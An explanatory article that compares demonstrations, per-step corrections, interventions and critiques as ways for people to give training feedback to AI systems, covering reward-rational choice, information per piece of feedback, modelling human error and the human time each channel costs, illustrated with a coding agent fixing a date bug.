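# Choosing between demonstrations, corrections and critiques when overseeing AI

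## The four channels and how each one trains a model

People who build an AI system can rarely write down in code everything they want it to do, so they give feedback on its behaviour, and a training procedure adjusts the system towards what the feedback favours. A familiar kind of feedback for language models is the preference comparison, in which a person picks the better of two outputs. A person can also guide the system through four other channels. In a *demonstration*, they perform the whole task for the system to copy. In a *per-step correction*, they give the action that an expert would have taken at a single step, without taking control. In an *intervention*, they stop the system or take control from it while it is acting. In a *critique*, they wait for an output and then say in words what is wrong with it and perhaps how to fix it. Much of the research on these four channels comes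 from robotics, where it is called interactive imitation learning, and researchers have since applied the ideas to language models.

For example, a developer gives a coding agent a report that an application shows some dates a day late. The agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands inside a software project. In each turn, it writes a little reasoning and one command, then sees the result. For nine turns it searches and reads. At turn 10 it edits the file that formats dates for display, but the bug is in the parser, the file that reads dates in. Everything the agent does afterwards builds on that edit, and at turn 30 it submits a patch that doesn't fix the bug.

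Real runs go wrong in much this way. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, print one in which an agent spends 29 turns failing to locate a bug, until a stronger model takes over, finds it and writes a working patch. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, went through 20,574 recorded sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something an agent had done. In 11.6% of these the agent had misdiagnosed the project, and in 41% of those cases it had acted before it gathered enough information. (The figure for causes is the shakier one. A language model assigned the labels, and on causes it matched the experts' labels only 72% of the time.)

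The developer in the example has four ways to respond. They could write the whole fix themselves, recording every command from the first search to the final patch. They could read the log up to turn 10 and write down the command that should have been there, which opens the parser, without changing the agent's run. If they are watching live, they could stop the agent at turn 12, when it starts testing the wrong file, and then either leave it stopped or finish the job themselves. Or they could read the finished patch and comment: "The dates are already wrong before they reach this file. Fix the parser and undo this change." A developer might also rewrite the submitted patch, and this *edit* serves as a correction of the whole output.

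### The basic training terms

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to pick its next action from what it has seen so far, and it is usually a trained neural network. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. For a coding agent, the situation includes the files and the whole history of the run, which the model takes in before each turn. That history includes the model's own earlier reasoning, so a mistaken remark at turn 8 is part of the situation at turn 10. A *trajectory* is the sequence of situations and actions in one attempt at a task, here all 30 turns.

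A *reward* is a number that scores an action or a whole trajectory. If the project has automatic tests, the reward for a bug fix could be 1 when they all pass and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a policy by trial and error so that it collects more reward. Often no suitable number exists, because nobody has written a test for requirements like "leave unrelated files alone", so engineers train a second network, a *reward model*, to estimate the reward from human feedback. A *value function* estimates how much reward is still to come from a given situation.

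The usual raw material for a reward model is the *preference comparison*. The developer sees two patches for the date bug and picks one. In the standard model of that choice, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) sets out, the probability of preferring trajectory 1 to trajectory 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two. Equal rewards give an even chance, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training looks for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable.

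*Behaviour cloning* is ordinary supervised learning on demonstrations and needs no reward. For every situation the expert met, training raises the probability of the expert's action by lowering the loss −ln π(a | s). The loss is 0.69 if the policy gives the expert's action a probability of one half and 4.6 if it gives one in a hundred, so the largest penalties fall where the policy and the expert differ most. For language models, the same procedure is called *supervised fine-tuning*. Each turn of a demonstration becomes one training example, with the preceding history as the input and the expert's next turn as the target, so a 30-turn demonstration yields 30 examples. The loss excludes text that the environment returned, such as test results, because the agent doesn't need to learn to write it.

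*On-policy data* come from situations that the learner itself reached, such as the state of the project after the wrong edit at turn 10. A good demonstration would not include that situation, because an expert would not have made the edit. This gap between training and use is called covariate shift. Reinforcement-learning researchers often use "on-policy" more narrowly, for algorithms that learn only from the current policy's own recent actions. Here, the term also covers cases where the learner reached the situation but the action it learns to take there may come from somebody else.

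### From feedback to a training step

Demonstrations are used directly for behaviour cloning. The only requirement is that they consist of actions the learner can take. Meeting it takes some work for the coding agent, because a developer's ordinary commit records the final patch but not the search that led to it.

A per-step correction replaces the label on a situation the learner reached. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) represents it as a pair (aʳ, aʰ), where aʳ is the action the robot took and aʰ is the action the teacher's feedback implies. In an absolute correction, the teacher supplies aʰ directly. In a relative correction, the teacher supplies only a direction h, such as "further left", and the algorithm computes aʰ = aʳ + e·h with a small step size e. Relative corrections suit robot arms but have no obvious counterpart at turn 10, because no small adjustment turns editing one file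 into reading another. Once the developer has supplied the right command, the model again learns by copying. DAgger, the classic method of this kind, repeats a cycle of running the learner, labelling the situations it reached and retraining.

An intervention yields up to two signals, and a designer has to decide which to use. The first is that somebody stepped in. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an algorithm can take this as evidence that the preceding behaviour was bad and assign it a negative reward. The second signal exists only if the person takes over. Their actions from turn 12 onwards are a partial demonstration, starting from a situation the agent got itself into, and the agent can learn to copy them. A plain stop shows no alternative action, so the survey counts emergency stops as a supplement to other feedback, with too little information to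 learn a reward from on their own.

Critiques need the most processing because a sentence is neither an action nor a number. Usually, a model first receives the faulty patch with the comment and writes a revised patch. Supervised fine-tuning then teaches the model to produce the revised patch from the original request, without the comment. One can also reduce the comment to a score by classifying its tone, or have a language model turn it into code for a reward function. Some papers, including the survey, also use "critique" for a good-or-bad mark on a single piece of behaviour. Here the word always means a statement in words.

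A comment can also improve an agent's work without training the model. If the developer types it into the session, the agent may fix the patch at once but make the same mistake in the next project. *Let Me Teach You* (Borges, Tandon and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what language-model research can learn from the study of human teaching, lists feedback through the prompt as a separate mechanism from imitation and reinforcement learning. The comments train the model only if someone collects them and fine-tunes it on the results.

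### Three questions that separate the channels

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) puts these channels in a single framework by treating demonstrations, corrections, language and switching the AI off as choices that reveal a reward. But the differences matter more to someone who has to pick a channel, and three questions bring out most of them.

The channels differ in who determines the situations that receive feedback. In a demonstration, the expert's own competent actions lead from one situation to the next. In the other channels, the learner's behaviour, including its mistakes, produces the situations. Either the procedure or the developer then selects which situations get feedback. If the procedure asks for a label on every turn, the developer's attention has no influence on which turns get one. If the developer steps in only when something looks wrong,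 silence becomes informative but hard to interpret. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that silence can count as tacit agreement when people are free to speak up. In the example, the developer kept silent through turns 10 and 11, and a procedure that treated this as approval would reinforce the edit that caused the trouble.

The channels also differ in whether the human supplies an action or a judgement. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, distinguishes feedback on how to improve from feedback on how well the system did. The developer must know how to fix the bug to supply an action, but need only recognise a bad fix to judge one. With only a judgement, the learner has to find the better action largely by its own exploration. A critique falls somewhere in between. "Fix the parser" contains no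 command that the agent could copy, but gives it far more information than a low score. A ranking is especially uninformative because, as Borges and colleagues point out, learning that one output is better than another reveals little about how good either is or how to improve it.

Finally, feedback can come before, during or after the act. Feedback during the act can prevent damage, but some evidence is lost because nobody sees what the agent would have done between turn 12 and turn 30. It might have noticed the failing tests and gone back. When feedback comes after a finished run, the developer can compare the whole faulty trajectory with the improved one.

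| Channel | Who determines the situations | What the human supplies | When | Usual training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The expert | Actions | Before the learner acts | Copying (behaviour cloning) |
| Per-step correction | The learner | An action | After the step, without taking control | Relabelling the step, then copying |
| Intervention | The learner, until the human steps in | A judgement (the stop), plus actions if the human takes over | During the run | Reward or value learning from the stop; copying the takeover |
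| Critique | The learner | A judgement in words, perhaps with advice | After the output | Refining the output, then copying the result |

When developers choose how to give feedback, they mostly comment afterwards. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to public logging. A turn in this data is one user prompt plus everything the agent does in response, which can include many commands. In sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in words after about 46%. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3%. In the 1,504 episodes where Tang and colleagues could see from the log how a problem ended, the agent fixed it after the developer objected in 91.5% and the developer took over in 5.5%. The true share of takeovers is probably higher, because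 the conversation log doesn't show when a developer repairs the code in an editor without saying so.

These habits show which feedback accumulates without anybody organising it. They do not show that critiques train a model best, because typing a complaint is simply the easiest thing to do in a chat window. People seem to reserve interventions for a particular kind of trouble. In the developer survey behind *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), respondents stepped in mainly when the agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. Many wanted the agent to pause by itself, 65% of them before changes to critical, production or security-sensitive code and 57% when the instructions were ambiguous.

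### Human experts and model experts

In this literature, "expert" means whatever supplies the right action, which is often not a person. Santana allows for a human operator, a scripted controller or an already trained policy. In robotics, using non-human experts goes back to DAgger, which requires a label for every situation the learner visits. That would be too much work for a human, according to *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation*, so the expert was usually another algorithm.

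Many recent studies of language models use a stronger model as the expert. Lauffer and colleagues used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to train their larger student, a model with 32 billion parameters, and mention human experts as a possible extension. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including demonstrations and corrections, on simulated robots and driving tasks. They generated all the feedback from trained policies and known rewards, added random noise to imitate human error, and called for studies with human subjects to determine the right amount of noise. Public datasets also contain little human behaviour. Baumann and colleagues list ten earlier datasets of coding agents' work, none of which contains prompts written by real users.

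A model expert is useful because it works at any hour and other researchers can repeat the experiment. But it differs from the developer in ways that affect the choice of channel. In the experiments of Lauffer and colleagues, the switch from student to expert came at a random turn, whereas a person has to notice the problem first and may notice it late. The expert model also received no hint that another model had written the earlier turns. A developer who takes over at turn 12 knows that the work so far is somebody else's and has to read it before doing anything useful.

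Studies that use a model as the expert therefore test the form of the feedback. They can show that, given an expert of a certain quality, a thousand corrected trajectories train a better agent than a thousand demonstrations, but they don't measure how many hours a person would need to produce either set or how often that person would make mistakes.

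## How much one piece of feedback tells the learner

A developer who records a 30-turn fix usually teaches the agent more than one who clicks on the better of two patches. But how much each teaches depends on what else the developer could have done and how reliably they choose what they want, and under some conditions the click teaches more. Researchers compare kinds of feedback on a common scale by treating each one as a choice.

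### Feedback as a choice

Jeon and colleagues call the approach *reward-rational choice*. The learner interprets a piece of feedback by starting with the set of options the person could have chosen. In a preference comparison, these are the two outputs on the screen. In a demonstration, the set is implicit and very large, because the person isn't shown a list and could have performed any trajectory.

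Next, one translates each option into behaviour of the system. This step is necessary because a reward function scores trajectories and cannot score a sentence or the press of an off switch. The translation is a function ψ, which turns a choice c into the trajectory ψ(c). Finally, one assumes that people tend to choose options whose behaviour earns more reward:

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

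where r is the reward function and the sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The *rationality coefficient* β expresses how reliably the person's choices follow the reward. At β = 0 they choose at random. Between an option worth 1 and an option worth 0, they choose the better one 73% of the time at β = 1 and 95% of the time at β = 3. With two options and β = 1, the formula reduces to the standard model of a preference comparison.

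One justification for the exponential form starts with a person who settles for "good enough", so that their choices fall short of the best option by some average amount. The probability distribution that meets this condition and assumes nothing else has this form, and a larger shortfall means a smaller β.

A learner uses the formula in reverse to infer the reward from the feedback. It starts with a probability for each candidate reward function, multiplies it by the probability that someone with that reward would have given this feedback, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The same calculation can combine different kinds of feedback, each with its own β, as long as the pieces of feedback are independent once the reward is fixed. Demonstrations, corrections, switching off and language then differ only in the options a person can choose from and the behaviour each option stands for.

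| Feedback | Options | Behaviour the choice stands for | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself | exp(β · r(demonstration)) / Σ exp(β · r(trajectory)), over all trajectories |
| Correction (a push on a robot arm) | Every possible push at that moment | The robot's path, bent smoothly through the new position | exp(β · r(bent path)) / Σ exp(β · r(bent path′)), over all pushes |
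| Switching off | Off, or doing nothing | Off: the run so far, then standing still. Nothing: the full run | exp(β · r(stopped run)) / [exp(β · r(stopped run)) + exp(β · r(full run))] |
| Language | Every sentence the person might have used | An even mix of all trajectories that fit the sentence | exp(β · average r of fitting trajectories) / the same term summed over all sentences |

A variant of the formula fits better for a per-step correction, such as the right command at turn 10. It scores the action by its long-run value, which is the reward expected from taking that action and acting well afterwards. An edited patch is simpler still. The developer evidently prefers the rewritten version to the agent's, so the edit is a comparison between two outputs.

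The learner also treats switching the agent off as a comparison. If the developer stops the agent at turn 12, the learner infers that the developer prefers the project as it stands to what the full run would have produced. This assumes the developer could foresee the full run, which is a lot to assume about someone watching a coding agent.

The language row shows why the unchosen options matter. A robot that stands still obeys the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stand still would probably have said so. Because that instruction was also an option, the formula treats its absence as evidence that the person wants something else. Unchosen options also limit what the learner can infer from a correction. In a small grid world with a rug between the robot and its goal, every push leaves the robot on some path to the goal, so a push is informative about the rug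 but not about how much the person values reaching the goal. A demonstration is informative about both, because the person could have demonstrated a path that never reaches the goal.

The learner can misread feedback because it has to guess which options the person was choosing between. Suppose a developer uses a slow text search while demonstrating a fix because they have never heard of a faster tool. If the learner assumes the developer knew about the faster tool, it will wrongly infer that they dislike it.

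### Counting the information in bits

Entropy, H = −Σ p · log₂ p, measures the uncertainty in a belief in bits. Four equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 2 bits. The expected information in a piece of feedback is the entropy before it arrives minus the average entropy afterwards.

Suppose a user has one of four goals, A to D, and the system considers them equally likely. Each goal has one matching option, worth 1 under that goal and 0 under the others. There are also 20 useless options, worth 0 under every goal.

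A comparison shows the user options A and B. At β = 1, a user with goal A picks option A with probability e/(e + 1) = 0.731, and a user with goal B picks it with probability 0.269. Users with goal C or D don't care and pick option A half the time. If the user picks A, dividing these four probabilities by their sum gives the new beliefs: 0.366, 0.134, 0.25 and 0.25. Their entropy is 1.920 bits, so the answer gives the learner 0.080 bits of information. Picking B would give the same amount.

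In a demonstration, the user chooses freely among all 24 options. At β = 1, the option that matches the user's goal has weight e = 2.718 and the other 23 have weight 1, for a total of 25.718. The user picks a useless option with probability 20/25.718, or 78%. Useless options are equally likely under every goal, so the system learns nothing from them. The other 22% of demonstrations show one of the four goal options. The system's belief in the matching goal then rises from 0.25 to e/(e + 3) = 0.475, and its belief in each of the others falls to 0.175. This reduces the entropy by 0.170 bits, to 1.830. On average, a demonstration provides 0.222 × 0.170 = 0.038 bits, about half as much as a comparison.

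At β = 3 the order reverses, and a demonstration gives the learner more information than a comparison. After a comparison the beliefs are 0.476, 0.024, 0.25 and 0.25, a gain of 0.362 bits. A demonstration now shows a goal option 53.6% of the time. When it does, the belief in that goal rises to 0.870, a gain of 1.237 bits. The average gain from a demonstration is therefore 0.536 × 1.237 = 0.663 bits.

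The same example can include a stop. The robot is heading to A, and the user either switches it off, which is worth 0, or lets it continue.

| Expected information in bits | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 3 | β very large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of two goal options | 0.080 | 0.236 | 0.362 | 0.5 |
| Demonstration | 0.038 | 0.231 | 0.663 | 2 |
| Stop, or no stop | 0.030 | 0.092 | 0.144 | 0.204 |

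The stop tells the learner little because three users in four have nothing to gain or lose from it. If arriving at a wrong goal earned −1 instead of 0, the stop would give 0.121 bits at β = 1, four times as much, and the comparison would rise to 0.236 bits. The formula depends only on the product of β and the reward, so scaling up the rewards has the same effect as making the user more careful.

### Why demonstrations are not always the most informative

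The same reversal appeared in larger simulations. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) calculated the information in demonstrations, comparisons and emergency stops for simulated people with the same β in all three. Comparisons were the most informative at low β and demonstrations at high β. Demonstrations can reveal more because they are a choice from so many more options, but an unreliable person with many options will often pick one that reveals nothing. A comparison removes those options in advance, but it may also leave out the option that matters. In the example above, the pair includes the user's actual goal only half the time.

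This conflicts with the popular rule of thumb of starting with demonstrations and refining with comparisons. Jeon and colleagues found support for that rule in simulated grid worlds where an algorithm chose its own questions. Demonstrations narrowed the possible rewards quickly at first and then levelled off, after which comparisons did better. But their simulated people never made mistakes, which amounts to an infinite β. The rule may well be sound for a developer who knows the codebase, but it has less support for someone struggling with an awkward interface.

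Even with a perfect teacher, which type of feedback tells the learner most depends on how much feedback there is. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how far each type narrowed the set of possible rewards. Demonstrations narrowed it most with five queries of each type, but comparisons did with unlimited queries, and the paper proves that the result for unlimited queries holds in general. A demonstration shows only that the best trajectory beats the alternatives from the same starting point, whereas comparisons can also rank two mediocre trajectories, or two that start in different places. Emergency stops narrowed the set least in both cases.

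In one of the paper's experiments, on a grid with lava, stops taught a better reward than comparisons when the teacher drew queries at random. This is because people stop a robot when it is about to enter the lava, while two random trajectories seldom differ in whether they touch it. A person who intervenes only when a lot is at stake selects the informative moments for the learner.

Larian and colleagues also prove that even unlimited feedback in a single environment can leave the reward ambiguous, because people can reveal preferences only between outcomes that are possible there. A developer whose project has no security-sensitive files will never show the agent how to treat them. More feedback of any type from the same project won't help, but feedback from a second project might.

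### The danger of trusting people too much

A learner doesn't know a person's β and has to assume or estimate it. Many methods set it to 1. Ghosal and colleagues compared the two approaches on a 10-by-10 grid with tiles in four colours, where the reward depended on which colours the agent stepped on. They first fitted β to feedback that simulated people gave five times for each of four known reward functions. The learner then received five pieces of feedback about an unknown reward. When people were very unreliable, the learner with the fitted β chose much better behaviour than the one that assumed β = 1, and did about as well as one that knew the true value.

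Overestimating people's reliability did a lot of harm to the learner's behaviour, while underestimating it did little. The four-goal example shows why. Suppose the user wants A but picks B by mistake, which happens in 27% of such comparisons at β = 1. A learner that assumes β = 1 lowers its belief in A from 25% to 13%. One that assumes β = 3 lowers it to 2.4%, and one that assumes β = 10 lowers it to about 0.002% and would then need a lot of correct feedback to recover. In general, the probability the learner assigns to a mistaken choice under the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. If people never err, the true reward remains among the best explanations of their feedback at any assumed β, and a low value only makes the learner slower to become confident.

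So a designer who can't measure β should guess low, unless the learner also chooses which type of feedback to ask for. In one simulation, people were much better at comparisons (β = 10) than at demonstrations (β = 0.1). A learner that assumed β = 1 for every type of feedback underestimated β for comparisons and so passed over its best source of information.

Real people also err in systematic ways that no value of β describes exactly. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted, paid attention only to the most intense moments, or were too optimistic about outcomes. Fitting β helped with the first two biases. For demonstrators with both, it cut the learner's regret (the share of reward the learner missed compared with acting on the true reward) from 0.37 to 0.11, while a learner with a perfect model of the biases reached 0.05. Fitting β didn't help at all with optimism. An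 optimist plans for a world that behaves differently from the real one, and the resulting mistakes don't look like random noise around good behaviour.

The user study in the same paper had seven participants. Each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, which were shown on the screen. The researchers deliberately made demonstrating hard. The interface ran at six steps a second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the participant pressed nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how many steps each trajectory spent on each colour. The researchers fitted β on four of the reward functions and tested on the fifth.

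The fitted β led to better results than β = 1 with demonstrations (p = 0.02), but made no clear difference with comparisons (p = 0.34) because participants answered those almost perfectly anyway. The gain was clearest when the algorithm could choose between the two types (p = 0.0001). However, the study had only seven participants, and its interface was designed to cause mistakes, so it was bound to show a benefit from modelling them. The study is good evidence that the same person can have very different values of β for two types of feedback, but weak evidence of how large the difference is in ordinary work. The calibration step is also hard to copy there because it requires people to pursue a reward specified by the researcher.

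### What a critique can add

The likelihood for language covers critiques in principle, but nobody can list every sentence a developer might have typed. In *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) instead ask how many attempts a learner needs. In their setting, the learner tries something, receives a comment in words, and tries again, without ever seeing the reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses about the task, each detailed enough to determine the reward for any attempt, and discards those that conflict with the comments.

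Their measure of difficulty is the *transfer eluder dimension*. Imagine a series of attempts, each followed by a comment. An attempt counts if two hypotheses that both fit all the earlier comments still disagree noticeably about what it would earn. The dimension is the length of the longest series in which every attempt counts. It is roughly the number of times the learner can still be surprised. If comments are informative, the hypotheses that fit the first few will largely agree about what any further attempt would earn, so the dimension is small.

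The standard example is a hidden solution of L steps, with S possible choices at each step and a reward only if every step is right. Leaving out constant factors, the dimension grows as follows for a coding session of 30 turns with ten plausible commands at each turn.

| What the learner hears about a failed attempt | Growth | L = 30, S = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that it failed | S to the power L | 10³⁰ |
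| Where the first mistake was | S × L | 300 |
| What should have been done at the first mistake | L | 30 |
| The whole correct solution | Constant | 1 |

The exponential saving comes from telling the agent where the mistake is. If the developer writes "you went wrong at turn 10", the agent can keep the first nine turns and search only the alternatives at the tenth. If it is told only that the tests failed, it can rule out just one sequence among 10³⁰. Including the right command cuts the search by another factor of ten. In this example, a critique with that advice contains the same information as a per-step correction.

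The advantage is smaller in practice than these figures would imply, because a real bug has many acceptable fixes and a trained agent doesn't search blindly. The measure also counts only the learner's attempts and ignores the person's effort, even though finding the first mistake in a 30-turn log is much more work than noticing a failed test.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, the learner must be able to work out what each hypothesis implies about reward, and the true hypothesis must be among those it considers. Second, the learner must be able to tell whether a comment contradicts a hypothesis. Third, the comments can be noisy but must be unbiased, meaning that no other hypothesis fits them better on average than the true one. A developer who keeps blaming the display code when the parser is at fault breaks the third assumption, and more comments of that kind would only reinforce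 the mistake.

Under these assumptions, Xu and colleagues prove that their algorithm, HELiX, brings the average shortfall per attempt towards zero, and does so faster when the dimension is small. They also prove that comments are never harder to learn from than rewards by this measure, provided the comments distinguish between any two hypotheses that imply different rewards. In Battleship and Minesweeper, a version built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated several hypotheses at each turn and weighed actions against all of them. It scored higher than the same model following a single line of reasoning. The learning happens within a session and doesn't change the model's weights.

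The transfer eluder dimension can also overstate a task's difficulty. If a comment identifies the best action but reveals nothing about the rewards of the other actions, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner only needs to take the action identified.

### Information per unit of cost

A demonstration usually takes longer than a comparison, so the two should be compared by expected information per unit of time. In the four-goal example at β = 3, a demonstration carries 1.83 times as much information as a comparison (0.663 against 0.362 bits), so it is the better choice only if it takes less than 1.83 times as long. At β = 1, it would have to take less than half as long as a comparison. If the user is reliable at comparing (β = 3) but not at demonstrating (β = 1), a comparison carries almost ten times as much information as a demonstration, even before accounting for time. The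 time each takes has to be measured with real annotators.

The calculation applies to individual questions as well as to types of feedback. A comparison of two useless options gives the learner no information at any β. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a comparison reveals only one choice, while a demonstration reveals an action at every step. The robot in the thesis therefore picks the comparison with the highest expected information.

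Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, add the chance that the person will answer at all. Their robot learns to avoid side effects, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. It groups similar situations together and asks more questions in the groups where recent feedback contradicted its expectations. It then picks a format, such as approval, a correction, a ranking or a demonstrated action, by the score

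(chance of an answer) / (V × cost) + a bonus for formats it has seldom used.

V measures how far the robot's model still differs from the feedback after training on it, though the paper calls V the information gain of the format. The score divides by V, so it favours formats from which the model has learned well. That is a reasonable aim, but it is different from favouring formats that give the most information per unit of cost.

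In four simulated domains, this method caused no more side effects than the alternatives, which included a method based on information gain with a fitted β. Corrections were the most efficient single format, though they need constant supervision. The best order of formats varied, which is a reason to let the algorithm adapt the order instead of fixing it in advance. Demonstrated actions worked better before corrections when the robot had to push a box, but after them in the room with vases. However, no person answered the robot's questions live. The feedback was simulated in three of the domains, and in the fourth, an Atari game, it came from existing recordings of people's play and gaze. The method also assumes that answers are accurate and that the robot knows beforehand how much effort each format takes and how likely the person is to answer, so the experiments don't show how well it would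 work with people who get tired or make mistakes.

### When the model of the person is wrong

Everything so far assumes that people choose what they want the system to do. Someone who knows that a system is learning from them may instead choose what teaches it best. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes a person showing a robot how to cross a garden, either by a path or over the grass. If the grass is allowed, a *literal* person takes either route, while a *pedagogic* person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. A robot that expects teaching therefore concludes, when it sees somebody take the path, that the grass is almost certainly forbidden. That conclusion is far too strong if the person was literal. A robot that expects literal behaviour learns too little from a pedagogic person.

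Milli and Dragan prove that, in any task where the person and robot share a payoff, learning too little is a safer error than learning too much.

1. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic person, so with that person it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. The pedagogic person adapts to the literal robot, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with the same robot.
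3. The literal robot is the best partner for a literal person, so that pair does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

A pedagogic robot with a literal person therefore comes last. A literal robot with a pedagogic person comes second, even though that pair is also mismatched.

Milli and Dragan then checked this against demonstrations from 60 people in an earlier experiment, some of whom knew that another person would learn from what they did. The literal robot inferred the reward at least as accurately as the pedagogic one even from the people who were trying to teach, although the difference was not statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When they simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed.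 The mixture doesn't explain the whole gap, so real teachers must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

A model that better predicts what people do can be worse for inferring what they want. Milli and Dragan construct an example with two possible goals, three possible actions and nine observations. One model assigns the observed actions four times the probability that the other does. But when the learner infers goals from these actions, the first model gives the true goals a joint probability of 12.5%, against 14.8% for the second. The first model predicts better because it is right about how often people take an action that only one goal can explain, but the learner can identify the goal from such an action under either model. The first model does worse on the one action that both goals can produce, which is where the learner needs help telling the goals apart.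 A designer who tests a model of human feedback only by how well it predicts the feedback can therefore pick the wrong one.

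## What each channel costs in human time

The time a person spends producing feedback is only part of what it costs. They may also have to watch the system until something needs correcting, find their way back into a project, and repeat work because the first attempt was unusable. The full cost of one usable piece of feedback is

total = producing time + watching time + switching time + cost of discarded feedback.

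Producing time includes the time a person spends reading what they need to before they can respond. Watching time covers every live run they follow, including those where nothing goes wrong. Switching time is the time they spend leaving other work and finding out what state the project is in. If only a share k of the feedback is usable, the total time per usable piece is the sum of these three divided by k, because it includes the time spent on rejected feedback.

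### The date bug in minutes

The times below are invented to show how the rule works. The coding agent takes one minute per turn, so a full run lasts half an hour, and one run in three goes wrong. Automatic tests show which finished runs failed, so the developer reads only those. One in five demonstrations and takeovers is unusable, as is one in four corrections and critiques.

| Channel | Producing | Watching | Switching | Discarded | Total |
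|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of the whole fix | 35 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
| Per-step correction at turn 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Intervention at turn 12, with takeover | 15 | 72 | 5 | 23 | 115 |
| Critique of the finished patch | 7 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 16 |

The takeover takes less than half as long as a demonstration, but an intervention still takes more human time than anything else in the table, because the developer also watches 12 minutes of the run that fails and 60 minutes of the two that succeed. The watching time per intervention grows as the agent improves. If only one run in ten goes wrong, it rises to 282 minutes and the total rises to more than six hours.

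Whether the time spent watching the agent counts as feedback time depends on why the developer is there. If the agent could damage a live database, somebody has to watch it anyway, so that time counts toward running the agent safely and the feedback takes only 25 minutes. The channel that takes the least time isn't necessarily the best choice, since a correction may teach the agent more or less than a demonstration does.

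### Writing an answer and judging one

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives an early set of timings for language models. The task was to answer an ambiguous factual question in about 65 words, using supplied passages. The team that built the original dataset reported that writing one answer took about 15 minutes. Wu and colleagues' workers took about 6 minutes per question to mark the errors in a model's answer and rewrite it, and about the same time to compare four answers in pairs. At $16.50 an hour, a written answer would have cost about $4.13. Either kind of feedback cost $1.65, but marking the errors also showed which sentence was wrong.

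Judging also takes less time than producing when the work fills most of a day. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found that experts took an average of 404 minutes (self-reported) to produce a deliverable and 109 minutes (logged by software) to assess a model's version. Assessment took 27% as long as production, compared with 40% for the short answers.

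A better model does little to reduce those 109 minutes. Lijo (2026) points out in *Counting the Bandages* that even a perfect, instant model could make this work at most 3.7 times as fast if an expert still reviewed everything. With GPT-5, the strongest OpenAI model in the 2025 test, the work was only 1.12 times as fast, assuming the expert redid every deliverable that didn't beat the human one.

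Reviewing how an agent worked takes longer than reading its final patch. For *Counsel* (2026), annotators checked errors that a judge model had already flagged in agents' runs. They spent about 20 minutes on a run from τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, and 30 minutes on one that involved data-analysis code. The 7 minutes in the table would therefore be enough to comment on the patch, but probably not to explain where the run went wrong.

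The time spent on feedback is harder to estimate from measurements of ordinary programming, because developers review, edit and prompt in the same session. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), developers with access to AI spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, but that figure is based on 44 screen recordings and tools that are now old. In the more recent sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, developers who shared the coding with an agent took a median of 5.5 minutes per 100 committed lines. Those who left the coding to the agent took 10.7 minutes, longer than the 7.6 minutes for people who wrote everything themselves. Only 59.4% of the agents' code ended up in a commit. The session times exclude any work done before or after the session, so the true times are probably longer.

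### Takeovers and step labels

Yan, Gongye and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Robot Copilot for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning*, compared full demonstrations with takeovers on a robot arm. They trained a policy on 25 demonstrations, then added either 25 more or 25 clips of an operator taking over from the failing robot. The operators used a keyboard, a virtual-reality controller or the Copilot, a small tabletop arm that moves along with the robot. The table gives total collection time, with the retrained policy's success rate in brackets.

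| Task | Full demonstrations | Keyboard | Virtual reality | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting cubes | 1,233 s (40%) | 335 s (48%) | 267 s (62%) | 253 s (64%) |
| Putting a disk on a peg | 474 s (60%) | 261 s (66%) | 333 s (74%) | 227 s (86%) |

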